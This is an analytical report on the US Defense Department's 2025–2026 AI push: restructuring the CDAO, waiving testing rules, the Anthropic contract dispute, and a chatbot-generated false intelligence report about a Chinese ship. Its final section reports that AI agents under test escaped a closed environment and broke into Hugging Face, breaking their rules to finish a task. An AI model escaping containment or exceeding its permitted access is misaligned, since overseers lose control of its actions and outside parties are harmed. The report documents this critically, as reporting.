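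The CDAO also absorbed the Defense Digital Service (a small team that fixed urgent software problems), the Office of the Chief Data Officer, and the Maven and Advana programmes. It could make policy, develop technology and buy it. The department normally splits those powers among three under secretaries, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* (2025) points out.

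Steve Feinberg, the current deputy secretary, ended the CDAO's direct reporting line to him in a memo dated 14 August 2025. He gave "authority, direction, and control" of the office to Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise*. Feinberg wanted one person in charge of AI strategy and development, closer ties between research and use in the field, and a decision on who would manage Maven and Advana in the long term. He also gave Michael 60 days, until 13 October, to deliver an AI strategy. Hegseth issued the strategy on 9 January 2026, almost three months after the deadline, though Michael may have submitted a draft on time.

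The move put an extra person between the AI chief and Deputy Secretary Feinberg, and the Congressional Research Service calls it "an effective demotion". But Feinberg still gets the monthly reports on the Pace-Setting Projects, and the CDAO has to update his office on its data systems every 45 days.

### A new chief and a depleted staff

Cameron Stanley is the CDAO's fourth permanent chief since 2022. Craig Martell resigned in early 2024. Radha Plumb held the post from April 2024 to January 2025, and Douglas Matty took over in April 2025, DefenseScoop reports. Matty left in December to work on Golden Dome, the planned missile defence system, and his deputy, Andrew Mapes, stood in, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Stanley arrived in January 2026. He had led national security work at Amazon Web Services and had run Project Maven, the department's effort to search drone video with AI, ExecutiveGov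 reports.

The CDAO had been losing people for most of 2025. In February, Hegseth announced plans to cut 5 to 8 percent of the department's civilian workforce. TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning* reported that in April, 11 of the 14 people in the Defense Digital Service were about to take the administration's resignation offer, and their director planned to follow by 1 May. The CDAO was to take over much of their work. Margaret Palmieri, the CDAO's first deputy chief, decided to leave too, in what DefenseScoop called an exodus of leaders and technical staff. DefenseScoop also reports that in budget papers for fiscal 2026, officials wrote that the CDAO's chief technology officer "no longer exists or manages resources".

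Defense One (2025) gave the largest figure for staff losses, reporting in August that the CDAO had lost two top architects and their supporting staff, "nearly 60 percent of its workers". The report was about modernising Advana, so the percentage probably refers to the team doing that work rather than the whole office.

Most of these losses came before Feinberg's memo, so Michael's takeover can't have caused them. He inherited an office that was already short of engineers. Someone who expected AI to decide a war within a few years would want to keep the people who knew how to connect it to military data. But the administration was cutting staff across the government and doesn't seem to have targeted AI in particular.

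### One technology chief for six organisations

Hegseth made Michael the department's only chief technology officer (CTO), with the power to set technical direction for all of it. He did this in *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (Department of War, 2026), the first of the two companion memos of 9 January 2026, where he complained that several organisations were fighting over the same mission and that companies faced "a maze of competing front doors". He replaced three coordinating bodies (the Defense Innovation Steering Group, the Defense Innovation Working Group and the CTO Council) with a single CTO Action Group, which Michael chairs.

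The memo changed the reporting lines of only two of the six organisations that now make up what Hegseth calls the innovation ecosystem. The other four were already under Michael, and Hegseth didn't merge any of the six.

| Organisation | Main job | Line before August 2025 | Line after January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO | AI and data infrastructure | Deputy secretary | Michael |
| Defense Innovation Unit | Getting commercial products into use | Secretary | Michael supervises; the director keeps a legal line to the secretary |
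| Strategic Capabilities Office | New uses for existing weapons and near-term technology | Deputy secretary | Michael supervises; the director keeps a legal line to the deputy secretary |
| DARPA | High-risk research | Research and engineering | Michael |
| Test Resource Management Center | Test facilities and methods | Research and engineering | Michael |
| Office of Strategic Capital | Loans to companies that matter for defense | Research and engineering | Michael |

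The two legally required reporting lines remain because only Congress can remove them. In 2023 Congress ordered the head of the Defense Innovation Unit to report directly to the secretary, after senior officials reportedly said that reporting to research and engineering had "impeded its influence". According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*, the directors can, on paper, still try to bypass Michael, but Hegseth and Feinberg are unlikely to be sympathetic.

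In the memo, Hegseth blames the old confusion on the assumption that technology matures "on a predictable conveyor belt". He tells the six organisations to arrange their work around what they deliver, which might be a new technology, a product or a way of fighting, instead of around expected dates of maturity. He also orders each group of weapons programmes to set money aside, from fiscal 2028, for adding new capabilities quickly. The managers of a drone programme could use this money to add better navigation software that nobody had heard of when they wrote the budget. Both orders fit the no-forecast reading well, since neither requires anyone to know what is coming.

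In the other passage, Hegseth warns against "gizmo culture" and writes that "no wonder-weapon by itself creates advantage". Jim Mitre of RAND had put sudden wonder weapons first among the problems AGI might cause. Hegseth's view is closer to Jeffrey Ding's, that a technology brings benefits when people learn to use it widely. He also asks for secret capabilities "that only we possess" and accepts that some will take years. That would allow for an ambitious AI programme, but he doesn't mention one.

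### From fourteen priorities to six

Michael had already cut the department's list of critical technology areas from fourteen to six in a memo of 13 November 2025, according to the University of Arizona's *War Department refocuses on AI, hypersonics and directed energy* (2025). The list guides where the department puts research money and people. The six areas are applied artificial intelligence, biomanufacturing, contested logistics (supplying troops under attack), quantum and battlefield information dominance, scaled directed energy (lasers and microwaves), and scaled hypersonics.

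Applied AI comes first on the list, but the list is alphabetical, so its position doesn't show its rank. In the same memo, Michael told the whole department to become "AI-first", which is better evidence that AI ranks highly. No one has given a similar order for biomanufacturing, which is also on the list.

The word "applied" is more informative than AI's position on the list. The 2022 list had an entry for "Trusted AI and Autonomy". In his written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Science and Technology Posture*, Michael (2026) describes the department as moving beyond theoretical research and small trials. He says he picked the six areas for their likely near-term effect on the battlefield. He gave each area one accountable official, who runs "sprints" meant to produce something usable in months.

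A near-term test would tend to exclude AGI, unless Michael thought AGI was near. It would also exclude much research on controlling future systems, which yields no battlefield product within a few months. But five days later Michael told senators that the fourteen subjects had been a "laundry list", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). He said that dropped subjects such as space and microelectronics would keep their funding and attention, so a subject's absence from the shorter list doesn't prove that nobody works on it.

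### Splitting Advana

The second companion memo is about Advana, short for "advancing analytics". The department's accountants started it in 2019 to combine incompatible databases, because the department has never passed a full audit. Other offices found the combined data useful and built so many applications on Advana that it began to strain under the load. The Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026) is on the deputy secretary's letterhead, although press reports credit all three January memos to Hegseth.

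Feinberg divided Advana among three teams:

- The War Data Platform team takes the core, the layer of software that gathers data from many systems and presents it in a standard form. AI agents and other programs are supposed to draw on it.
- Advana for Financial Management keeps the accounting tools and supports the audit. Feinberg wants a clean result for the department's working capital fund in fiscal 2027 and for the whole department in fiscal 2028.
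- WDP Application Services sorts through everything else, moves what is worth keeping to the new platform and helps offices connect their own agents.

The data layer matters because military databases often describe the same thing differently. If the Army files a truck under one code and a transport command files it under another, an AI agent looking for spare trucks will miss some and count others twice.

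Feinberg gave the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) 60 days to plan the new platform and review every existing application. In June 2026, for instance, the office announced in *CDAO Transitions GAMECHANGER Policy Search Capabilities to GenAI.mil* (2026) that it was moving GAMECHANGER, a search tool for department policies, to GenAI.mil. To find engineers, Feinberg told the CDAO to hire through Tech Force, a new federal recruitment scheme, and to borrow technical staff from the Navy. Less than a year earlier, the administration's cuts had removed much of the team doing this work.

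In July 2026 the department gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for the platform's core integration work. ExecutiveGov reports that the order covers data operations, connecting tools, cybersecurity and a service desk. Its size suggests that the department takes its data problem seriously. It isn't evidence of what officials think future models will do, since both weak and strong models need well-organised data.

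### Did the move weaken the AI office?

Feinberg predicted that putting the CDAO under Michael would create "a powerful innovation engine", and a defense official promised that the move would add no layers of review. One former official told Breaking Defense that the change would be good news if it meant AI was becoming an ordinary part of the department's work, but worried that a research office was a strange place for technology the department should be "scrambling" to put into use.

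Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the armed forces would take the loss of the direct reporting line as a sign that AI wasn't a priority. He also noted that Feinberg's memo didn't mention the CDAO's links with the combatant commands, which run operations around the world. Michael Horowitz, whose theory of military adoption supports the tool reading, called demoting AI risky and thought it could work only if AI had reached "escape velocity" in the services, so that they no longer needed a powerful central office to push them.

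Shanahan's first prediction looks wrong. Within five months Hegseth had told all staff to use AI daily and had issued a strategy that put the CDAO at the centre of his best-known AI projects. Anyone in the department would find it hard to think that its leaders had lost interest.

The links with the commands seem to have survived too, at least by the CDAO's own account. Stanley (2026), in *Science and Technology Posture Hearing*, told Congress in May that Indo-Pacific Command co-leads two of the seven projects, and that his staff had worked with European Command to turn Maven into a shared command-and-control system. During the war with Iran, he said, the Maven team met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. He also claimed that since July 2025 the office had cut the time to award certain flexible contracts from years to "as little as 45 days", but he gave only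 this best case and no average.

None of this shows that Michael's control was the cause. GenAI.mil consists largely of commercial products, which the CDAO might have bought just as quickly under Feinberg. The war would have led any AI office to work more closely with the commands. It is also unclear whether Horowitz's condition holds, because much of the services' use of AI follows orders from the top, and adoption that depends on a commander's insistence hasn't reached escape velocity.

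When Hegseth went further in January, Shanahan predicted friction among Michael's staff, the CDAO and the two offices with their own legal reporting lines. He asked whether a company with a good idea should take it to the Action Group, to Michael, to one of the six organisations or to "all of the above". Michael told senators in May that unified control lets him reduce duplication, but he gave no example in his opening statement. There is also little public evidence of friction, though officials seldom disclose it.

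In July 2026, the department took unmanned and autonomous systems partly out of Michael's control by creating a manager for all of them, who reports directly to the deputy secretary, as the CDAO's chief once did. Michael's office provides only administrative support. The Department of War memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* describes drones and autonomous systems as "the most consequential battlefield innovation of this generation". Companies with swarm software can now approach the new manager's office as well as the CDAO's Swarm Forge.

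The decision supports Shanahan's general point that leaders have the offices they care about most report directly to them. Drones partly depend on AI, so the decision wasn't a rejection of AI. But an official who expected superintelligence soon would probably not have called drones the most consequential innovation of the generation.

### Delivery and anticipation

The CDAO's tasks fall into two groups: delivery, which means getting models, data and computing to users and measuring the results, and anticipation, which means forecasting what AI will be able to do, checking new models for dangerous or decisive abilities, and planning for AGI. The table is based on the memos, Holland & Knight's summary of them, and, for the fiscal 2026 defense act, *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the act's AI provisions.

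| Task | Who ordered it | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Support the seven Pace-Setting Projects and share the tools they produce | Hegseth | Delivery |
| Arrange for new models to be ready within 30 days of release | Hegseth | Delivery |
| Enforce data catalogs and order the release of data | Hegseth | Delivery |
| Restructure Advana and build the War Data Platform | Feinberg | Delivery |
| Measure the speed of deployment, use and effect on missions | Hegseth | Delivery |
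| Remove obstacles to AI, with the help of a Barrier Removal Board | Hegseth | Delivery |
| Set "objectivity" benchmarks for buying models | Hegseth | Delivery |
| Set criteria for military experiments with AI | Hegseth | Delivery |
| Promote safe environments where staff can try out AI | Congress | Delivery |
| Lead a team that assesses the department's AI models | Congress | Mostly delivery |
| Sit on a committee on advanced AI and AGI | Congress | Anticipation |

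Hegseth and Feinberg gave the CDAO only delivery tasks. The simulations in Ender's Foundry might also show how a much better model would change a battle, and the staff who prepare new models for use within 30 days would be among the first in government to notice a jump in ability. But nobody has publicly told the people doing this work to look for such a jump.

The assessment team that Congress ordered has to write a common framework for testing models by June 2027 and assess the department's major AI systems by January 2028. The framework covers performance, security and compliance with ethical principles, and companies will release many new models before it is finished. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year and can't be used only for research or testing. An agent that could run a month-long cyber operation might therefore escape the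 mandatory assessment if only 40 specialists used it.

The CDAO's senior posts follow the same pattern. As of September 2026, its website listed separate deputies for warfighting, intelligence and enterprise work, and a fourth for strategy, governance and partnerships. The February 2025 list, in the office's *CDAO Organizational Structure* (2025), was different and included a deputy for acquisition and assurance. Neither list has a senior title that refers to forecasting, frontier models or AGI, though the deputy for strategy, governance and partnerships may well have people who think about future models.

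In his written testimony, Stanley explains his office's purpose through the lessons of seven years of Project Maven, which he says the AI strategy records. The project's engineers found that good image recognition wasn't enough, because analysts were still moving between eight unconnected screens and a pile of PowerPoint slides. The best models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow", he writes. So the engineers sat with the analysts, studied how they made decisions and rebuilt the tools around them. This is the strongest support for the tool reading in the design of the offices, because an organisation that was only keeping up with its suppliers wouldn't need to send engineers to redesign how analysts work.

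The emphasis on delivery is older than the current push. In February 2022 the Pentagon under Hicks made the new CDAO responsible for making AI policy, removing barriers to adoption, building digital infrastructure, spreading proven tools and sending technical help in a crisis, but not for forecasting. Hegseth and Feinberg have made the office work faster without changing its basic purpose. This fits the continuity between the Biden and Trump AI strategies.

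Other parts of the government may be forecasting how AI will develop. Hegseth describes DARPA's job as creating and preventing "strategic surprise", and the White House's 2025 plan told other agencies to study foreign frontier AI. In the autumn of 2026 Michael became a vice chair of a White House task force that has 120 days to report on AI risks, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. An official could reasonably leave forecasting to these bodies and let the CDAO concentrate on delivery. For that to work, someone would have to pass the forecasts to the people who plan forces and buy models, and no public order gives anyone that job.

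Congress tried to fill the gap by requiring the secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff were to co-chair it, and its members were to include the services' second-in-command officers, Michael and the CDAO's chief. The committee must forecast the development of technologies that could lead to AGI, study what adversaries are doing, assess how such systems would affect commanders, and write policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including ways for people to override it. Congress left AGI undefined, as Lawfare notes, and provided no dedicated staff or budget. In March Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing within 60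 days and suggested that the committee examine whether AI could rapidly improve itself, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). On 30 June, three months after the deadline, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that the committee existed or had met, and no later announcement is known. The department doesn't have to announce the committee's formation, so it may be meeting in private. The committee must meet at least every three months, and Feinberg must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part of the report open to the public. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

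## How the push treats testing, alignment and limits on use

In the January 2026 strategy, Hegseth tells the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, and two meanings of the word could make sense there.

### What Hegseth may have meant by "imperfect alignment"

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. If Hegseth meant this, he was telling officials to accept AI that sometimes does the wrong thing. Managers in large bureaucracies also use the word to mean agreement among all the offices with a say in a plan, and if he was using it that way, he was telling officials to go ahead before everyone had signed off.

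The surrounding text of the strategy, issued by the Department of War, mostly suggests that "alignment" in this sentence means agreement among offices. The sentence appears under the heading "Speed Wins", in a passage about how fast the department learns and adopts, and Hegseth orders metrics for deployment speed immediately after it. He uses a form of the word two other times, both about agreement between policies. He says the strategy is "aligned with" the White House's action plan and that older AI guidance must be brought into line with the strategy. Shortly afterward, he tells officials to treat "equities", Pentagon jargon for the stake each office has in a decision, as they would in wartime. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer, discusses the sentence as part of the strategy's effect on the department's culture.

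The technical meaning is plausible because the document is about AI, and "alignment" was a standard term in the field long before 2026. "Risks" is also a slightly odd word for the effects of disagreement between offices, which usually causes delay. Emil Michael, who was about to argue with an AI company over limits on its model, would have known the technical sense. The drafters may have liked a phrase that covered both meanings.

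Even in the technical sense, imperfect alignment could mean mild or serious misbehaviour. A model might flatter its user or refuse a lawful request, or it might deceive its operators and resist being switched off. Hegseth mentions none of these, so his sentence is weak evidence of what he expects from future AI.

As the payoff example showed, someone who expects superhuman AI might add precautions if he fears losing control of it more than losing the race to China, and skip them if he fears losing the race more. If he skipped them, he would probably say what he thought the winner would gain. An official who sees AI as a tool would keep ordinary checks on accuracy and security but drop any that take more time than they save.

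Hegseth sounds most like the person who fears losing the race. But his reason is that whoever adopts AI fastest wins, which would be just as true of a race to use the AI of 2026.

### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

Hegseth told Michael to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets every month. The board can waive any requirement not set by statute, and it passes other obstacles up for an immediate decision. Hegseth's list of obstacles includes security approvals and "test and evaluation and certification".

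Only Congress can remove a requirement in law, but many of the rules that matter for AI are the department's own.

| Rule | What it requires | Basis | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing of major weapons | Realistic tests before full production | Statute | No |
| AI security policy under the fiscal 2026 defense act | Protection of AI systems against attack, and staff training | Statute | No, though the department writes the details |
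| Authority to operate | Security approval before software runs on a network | Partly law, partly policy | In part |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Human judgment over the use of force, and senior review | Department policy | Unclear |
| Manual 5000.101 on testing AI | Independent test data, among other things | Department policy | Apparently yes |
| Ethical principles of 2020 | AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable | Department policy | Apparently yes |

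Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. The weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...", which doesn't mean a person must approve each target. Senior officials must review most new weapons of this kind before development and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need, but not the separate legal review. Since only the deputy secretary can grant waivers, Michael's board may have no power over the directive, although Hegseth's wording makes no exception. Congress requires the department to report any change to the directive within 30 days.

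The directive was still in force in autumn 2026, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, and Courtney treats the testing manual as current in April 2026. The manual requires the government to test a model on data independent of what the contractor used to train it, because a model tested on its own training data appears more capable than it is. Independent data is much harder to find for a commercial chatbot, whose developer has trained it on a large part of the internet and seldom discloses exactly which part.

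The manual doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. Testers are supposed to build an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use. Each service sets its own standards, including sample sizes and which hostile tests a system must pass. Courtney gives the example of an Air Force model that predicts faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, its testers would start again and wouldn't be required to read the Air Force's results. Some of what Hegseth calls blockers is therefore waste that could be removed without making anyone less safe.

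Courtney writes that security approvals routinely take three to six months or longer in all three services he studied, while Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release. Hegseth's main remedy is reciprocity, under which one office accepts another's approval. This helps when a system is added to more networks, but someone still has to do the first check. In the Army, approval for an office network doesn't carry over to equipment in the field, where a system may have to work without a connection.

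Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have delayed someone. He would prefer a standing procedure with levels of certification, so that a low-risk tool approved by one service could go straight to the others. He would also make attacks on a model a normal part of testing it. His plan would probably save more time than a monthly meeting, and it would keep the checks.

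There is no known public list of the board's waivers. The board may have spent its meetings waiving duplicate paperwork, or it may have let systems into use with little testing.

Congress, by contrast, required the department to write a policy on the security of AI systems. The defense act that Trump signed on 18 December 2025 set a deadline of 180 days, or 16 June 2026. The threats listed in the act include tampering with a model, stealing it, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read. All of these come from an outside attacker. Systems that misbehave on their own are a matter for a futures committee, also required by the act, which is supposed to work out how people could override very advanced AI.

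### Fewer people to do the checking

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of major weapons and reports the results to Congress, and it issued the AI testing manual. In late May 2025, more than seven months before the AI strategy, Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

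The services still run their own tests, but they also want their programmes to succeed, which is why Congress created an independent testing office in the 1980s. The cut to that office left fewer independent experts to examine AI systems just as the department was about to buy many more of them. It applied to the testing of ships and missiles as much as AI, so it isn't evidence of a view about AI.

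The office that the department assigned in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI was also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, which found that the office had filled three of its ten authorised positions as of February 2026. Hiring freezes and resignations can leave posts empty, as can neglect, and the CDAO had lost many of its staff in 2025. But Hegseth ordered special powers to hire people who build AI and mentioned none for hiring people who check it.

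Annett and Giordano, who work at the department's National Defense University, warned in January that pressure to accelerate can make an institution less willing to evaluate and reconsider what it is doing. They wanted doctrine to specify where AI may inform a commander's decision and who is accountable for the result.

### "Responsible AI", objectivity and "any lawful use"

The department adopted its five ethical principles in 2020, during Trump's first term. The "governable" principle is the closest to what researchers mean by alignment. It requires that engineers be able to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage or switch off a system that shows it. In 2022 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, signed a strategy for putting the principles into practice. She called responsible AI a "force multiplier" and didn't want it treated as a box to tick before a system goes into use.

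Hegseth kept the term "responsible AI" but changed its meaning. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he required models to be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and of supplier policies that limit lawful military uses. He didn't repeal or mention the 2020 principles, but he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, so the principles' practical force depends on how the CDAO carries out that order.

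To enforce the demand about ideology, Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "objectivity", which would become a main criterion for buying models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a way of scoring the answers. Somebody has to decide which answers are objective, and that is much harder for a question about the causes of a war than for one about the range of a missile.

The order to remove ideology from "tuning" raises a further difficulty. After a model's initial training, developers tune it on examples of good and bad answers. This also teaches it to follow instructions, admit uncertainty and refuse dangerous requests, and is the main way developers align current models. The order therefore requires a test that can distinguish ideology from these other behaviours. A good test from the CDAO that also penalised invented facts could make the department's AI safer.

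AI companies usually publish an acceptable use policy and require customers to agree to it. Under the "any lawful use" clause, the supplier's contract can't forbid anything the law allows. The model may still refuse some requests if the company trained it to refuse them for everyone. Holland & Knight suggests that companies may have to consider separate military and civilian products.

Hegseth refuses to let suppliers set limits, which fits poorly with the idea that the department has no forecast and leaves safeguards to them. He relies on the law, most of which legislators wrote for people and ordinary weapons, and on the department's own rules, which officials can change. This hardly matters for a summarising tool, but if a system could run a month-long cyber operation unaided, a supplier's limits might be among the few controls the department couldn't waive. Someone preparing for such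 systems would want other controls to replace those limits.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The clause led to a fight within weeks. Anthropic's Claude had until then been the only AI model authorised for classified work, Ma reports. Anthropic was willing to supply the military but wouldn't allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reports that the company wanted explicit guardrails against both uses. The department said it would use Claude only lawfully and wouldn't accept any limit beyond the law.

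The talks failed in late February 2026. On 27 February Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude for military work too. The government had mainly used such powers against suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for spying or sabotage.

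The United States attacked Iran the next day, and the military used Claude in the attack and kept using it during the war. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports hints in an internal memo that Anthropic's AI was also involved in work on nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare. The department seems to have regarded Claude as too useful to stop using, even after declaring Anthropic a risk.

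Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C. In late March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction for the company, finding that the government had probably punished it for its public stance. The Washington case challenges a parallel designation under a different law, and such challenges go directly to the federal appeals court there. In April that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case.

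The appeals court hadn't ruled by 11 September, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Michael called the Washington case "more important", accused Anthropic of choosing a friendly court in California, and expected a decision within months. He said the company remained a supply-chain risk without an injunction in Washington. About 90 percent of the classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, and the rest was due to move by the end of September, roughly a month later than Trump had ordered. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called the company's quarrel with the administration a "kerfuffle" that was over. Michael replied that this applied to the rest of the government, but that the department still needed AI for all lawful purposes "in an unconstrained way".

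Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had explained the two limits in a public statement on 26 February. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but said that current frontier models weren't reliable enough to run them. On surveillance, he worried that current models could already combine scattered, harmless-looking records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale, and that the law hadn't caught up.

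The department argued that elected leaders and commanders answer for the use of force, and that a company infringes on the military's authority when it sets its own conditions. The same argument would apply to a company that sold trucks and wanted a say in where the Army drove them. It doesn't depend on how capable Claude is, as long as Claude is worth having. The department also had to assume that its own testers and lawyers could judge whether a model was reliable enough for a weapon. Amodei's limit was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which lets the department field autonomous weapons if they pass review.

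A supplier knows more than its customer about how its model fails. But if each supplier sets different limits, a commander may not know what his software will do until the middle of an operation. The department could have respected both positions by dropping Anthropic and buying from someone else. The designation went further by also barring contractors from using Claude in military work.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within a day of Trump's order. Under the part OpenAI published, the department may use the models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own where law or department policy requires human control. Officials could normally loosen a limit based on policy by loosening the policy, but OpenAI says the contract is tied to the rules as they stood when it signed. If that holds up, the company got something close to one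 of Anthropic's limits by citing the department's own directive.

The quarrel is weak evidence of whether officials expect superhuman AI, since neither side had to mention it. An official might object strongly to a vendor's limits because he expects very strong AI and doesn't want a private company to control it, or because he thinks of Claude as office software and resents a vendor telling him what he can do with it.

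### The false report about a Chinese ship

The clearest public case of unchecked AI output in the push was a false intelligence report that came from a chatbot. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and it circulated across the military in the spring, during the war with Iran. A CNN investigation, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), revealed the incident on 18 September.

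An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot details from the ship's manifest, other public information and classified signals intelligence. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which the military circulated. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and learned how the analyst had produced it. One of CNN's sources said it "almost started a war".

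CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying, which tool the analyst used, or whether that tool was a commercial chatbot or a government system. If the tool was GenAI.mil, the analyst broke the rules, because that platform was cleared only for unclassified material.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. An analyst who reads "these parts could be for centrifuges" in a chat window can see that it is a machine's guess, but Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officers treated the same guess as ordinary intelligence once it was in the usual report format. Several people presumably read the report before anyone questioned it. A human check stopped the operation, but only at the last stage.

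Directive 3000.09 wouldn't have helped, because it covers weapons and this was a chatbot that wrote a document. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and security, told the publication that supplied The Western Journal's article that the chatbot "probably shouldn't have been used in the way that it was being used". He thinks staff and leaders need training in when to use which kind of AI. That would help, but training on GenAI.mil has lagged far behind its use. It would be simpler to label every report that AI helped write and have a second analyst trace its main claim back to the original evidence.

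The chatbot was confidently wrong, and people believed it. It had no aims of its own, so this is the kind of failure that people who think of AI as a tool should care about most, and it counts against the department's management even if AI never gets much better. One source told CNN that similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, which supplied the underlying intelligence, answered CNN's questions. No procedural change in response to the case is publicly known.

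### What critics object to, and what the department replies

Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three senior Democrats, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate the failures. The senators think the agencies have put adoption and experimentation ahead of governance, and that Hegseth's strategy treats rules as obstacles. They also criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden-era order that limited the use of AI in national security work. They said that no report written with AI's help should contain errors introduced by AI, especially if it might lead to action against a nuclear-armed country.

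The senators cite a second case, the strike of 28 February on a primary school in Minab, Iran. United Nations investigators say it killed 157 people, about 123 of them children. It is much less clear here than in the case of the ship whether AI was at fault. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error. The Western Journal cites a later Bloomberg report that the military's own review found that outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and too much reliance on the Maven Smart System all contributed. These accounts are compatible, since relying too much on software is a human mistake, and one that officers are more likely to make when their leaders demand speed.

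The department generally responds to such worries by saying that it follows the law and keeps people in charge. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas asks what limits that promise sets. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to take feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians, but it doesn't specify how long an officer must spend on a target that software has suggested. A source familiar with military policy told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire.

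Unless the number of people checking targets grows as fast as the number of targets, each target gets less attention. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 officers each spend 12 hours a day checking targets. At 100 targets a day, they have 12 officer-hours for each one. At the 5,000 a day that an intelligence official said was possible with Claude, they have a little over 14 minutes. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a September hearing in Washington where this was the concern.

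People may also check less carefully when a machine has written the first draft. Defense One describes Wharton School research that found people using language models spend less and less time examining the results and sometimes follow the AI even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". The effect may be smaller among analysts in an operations centre, who have training and responsibilities that ordinary users lack, but they are also tired and in a hurry.

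Hegseth's case for speed can also be made on humanitarian grounds. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary, argued in 2021 that AI could reduce civilian deaths once it became better than people at recognising legitimate targets. He cited an analysis of civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan, which attributed about half of them to misidentification. If AI could prevent many such mistakes, spending a year on extra approvals would also lead to deaths. To find out whether it does prevent them, the department would have to compare how often strikes hit the wrong people with and without the software, and no such comparison is public.

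## What officials said in autumn 2026, and the "super intelligence" renaming

The false report about the Chinese ship came from a chatbot's mistake, but by September 2026 the companies that make chatbots were publicly worried about far more capable systems, and the department's leaders had to respond. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from a closed software environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online library where developers share models and data. They broke their own rules to finish a task they couldn't solve any other way, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a Hungarian newspaper article that draws on Politico. In early September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic, warned that AI might kill everyone. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI models' capabilities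 to advance more slowly.

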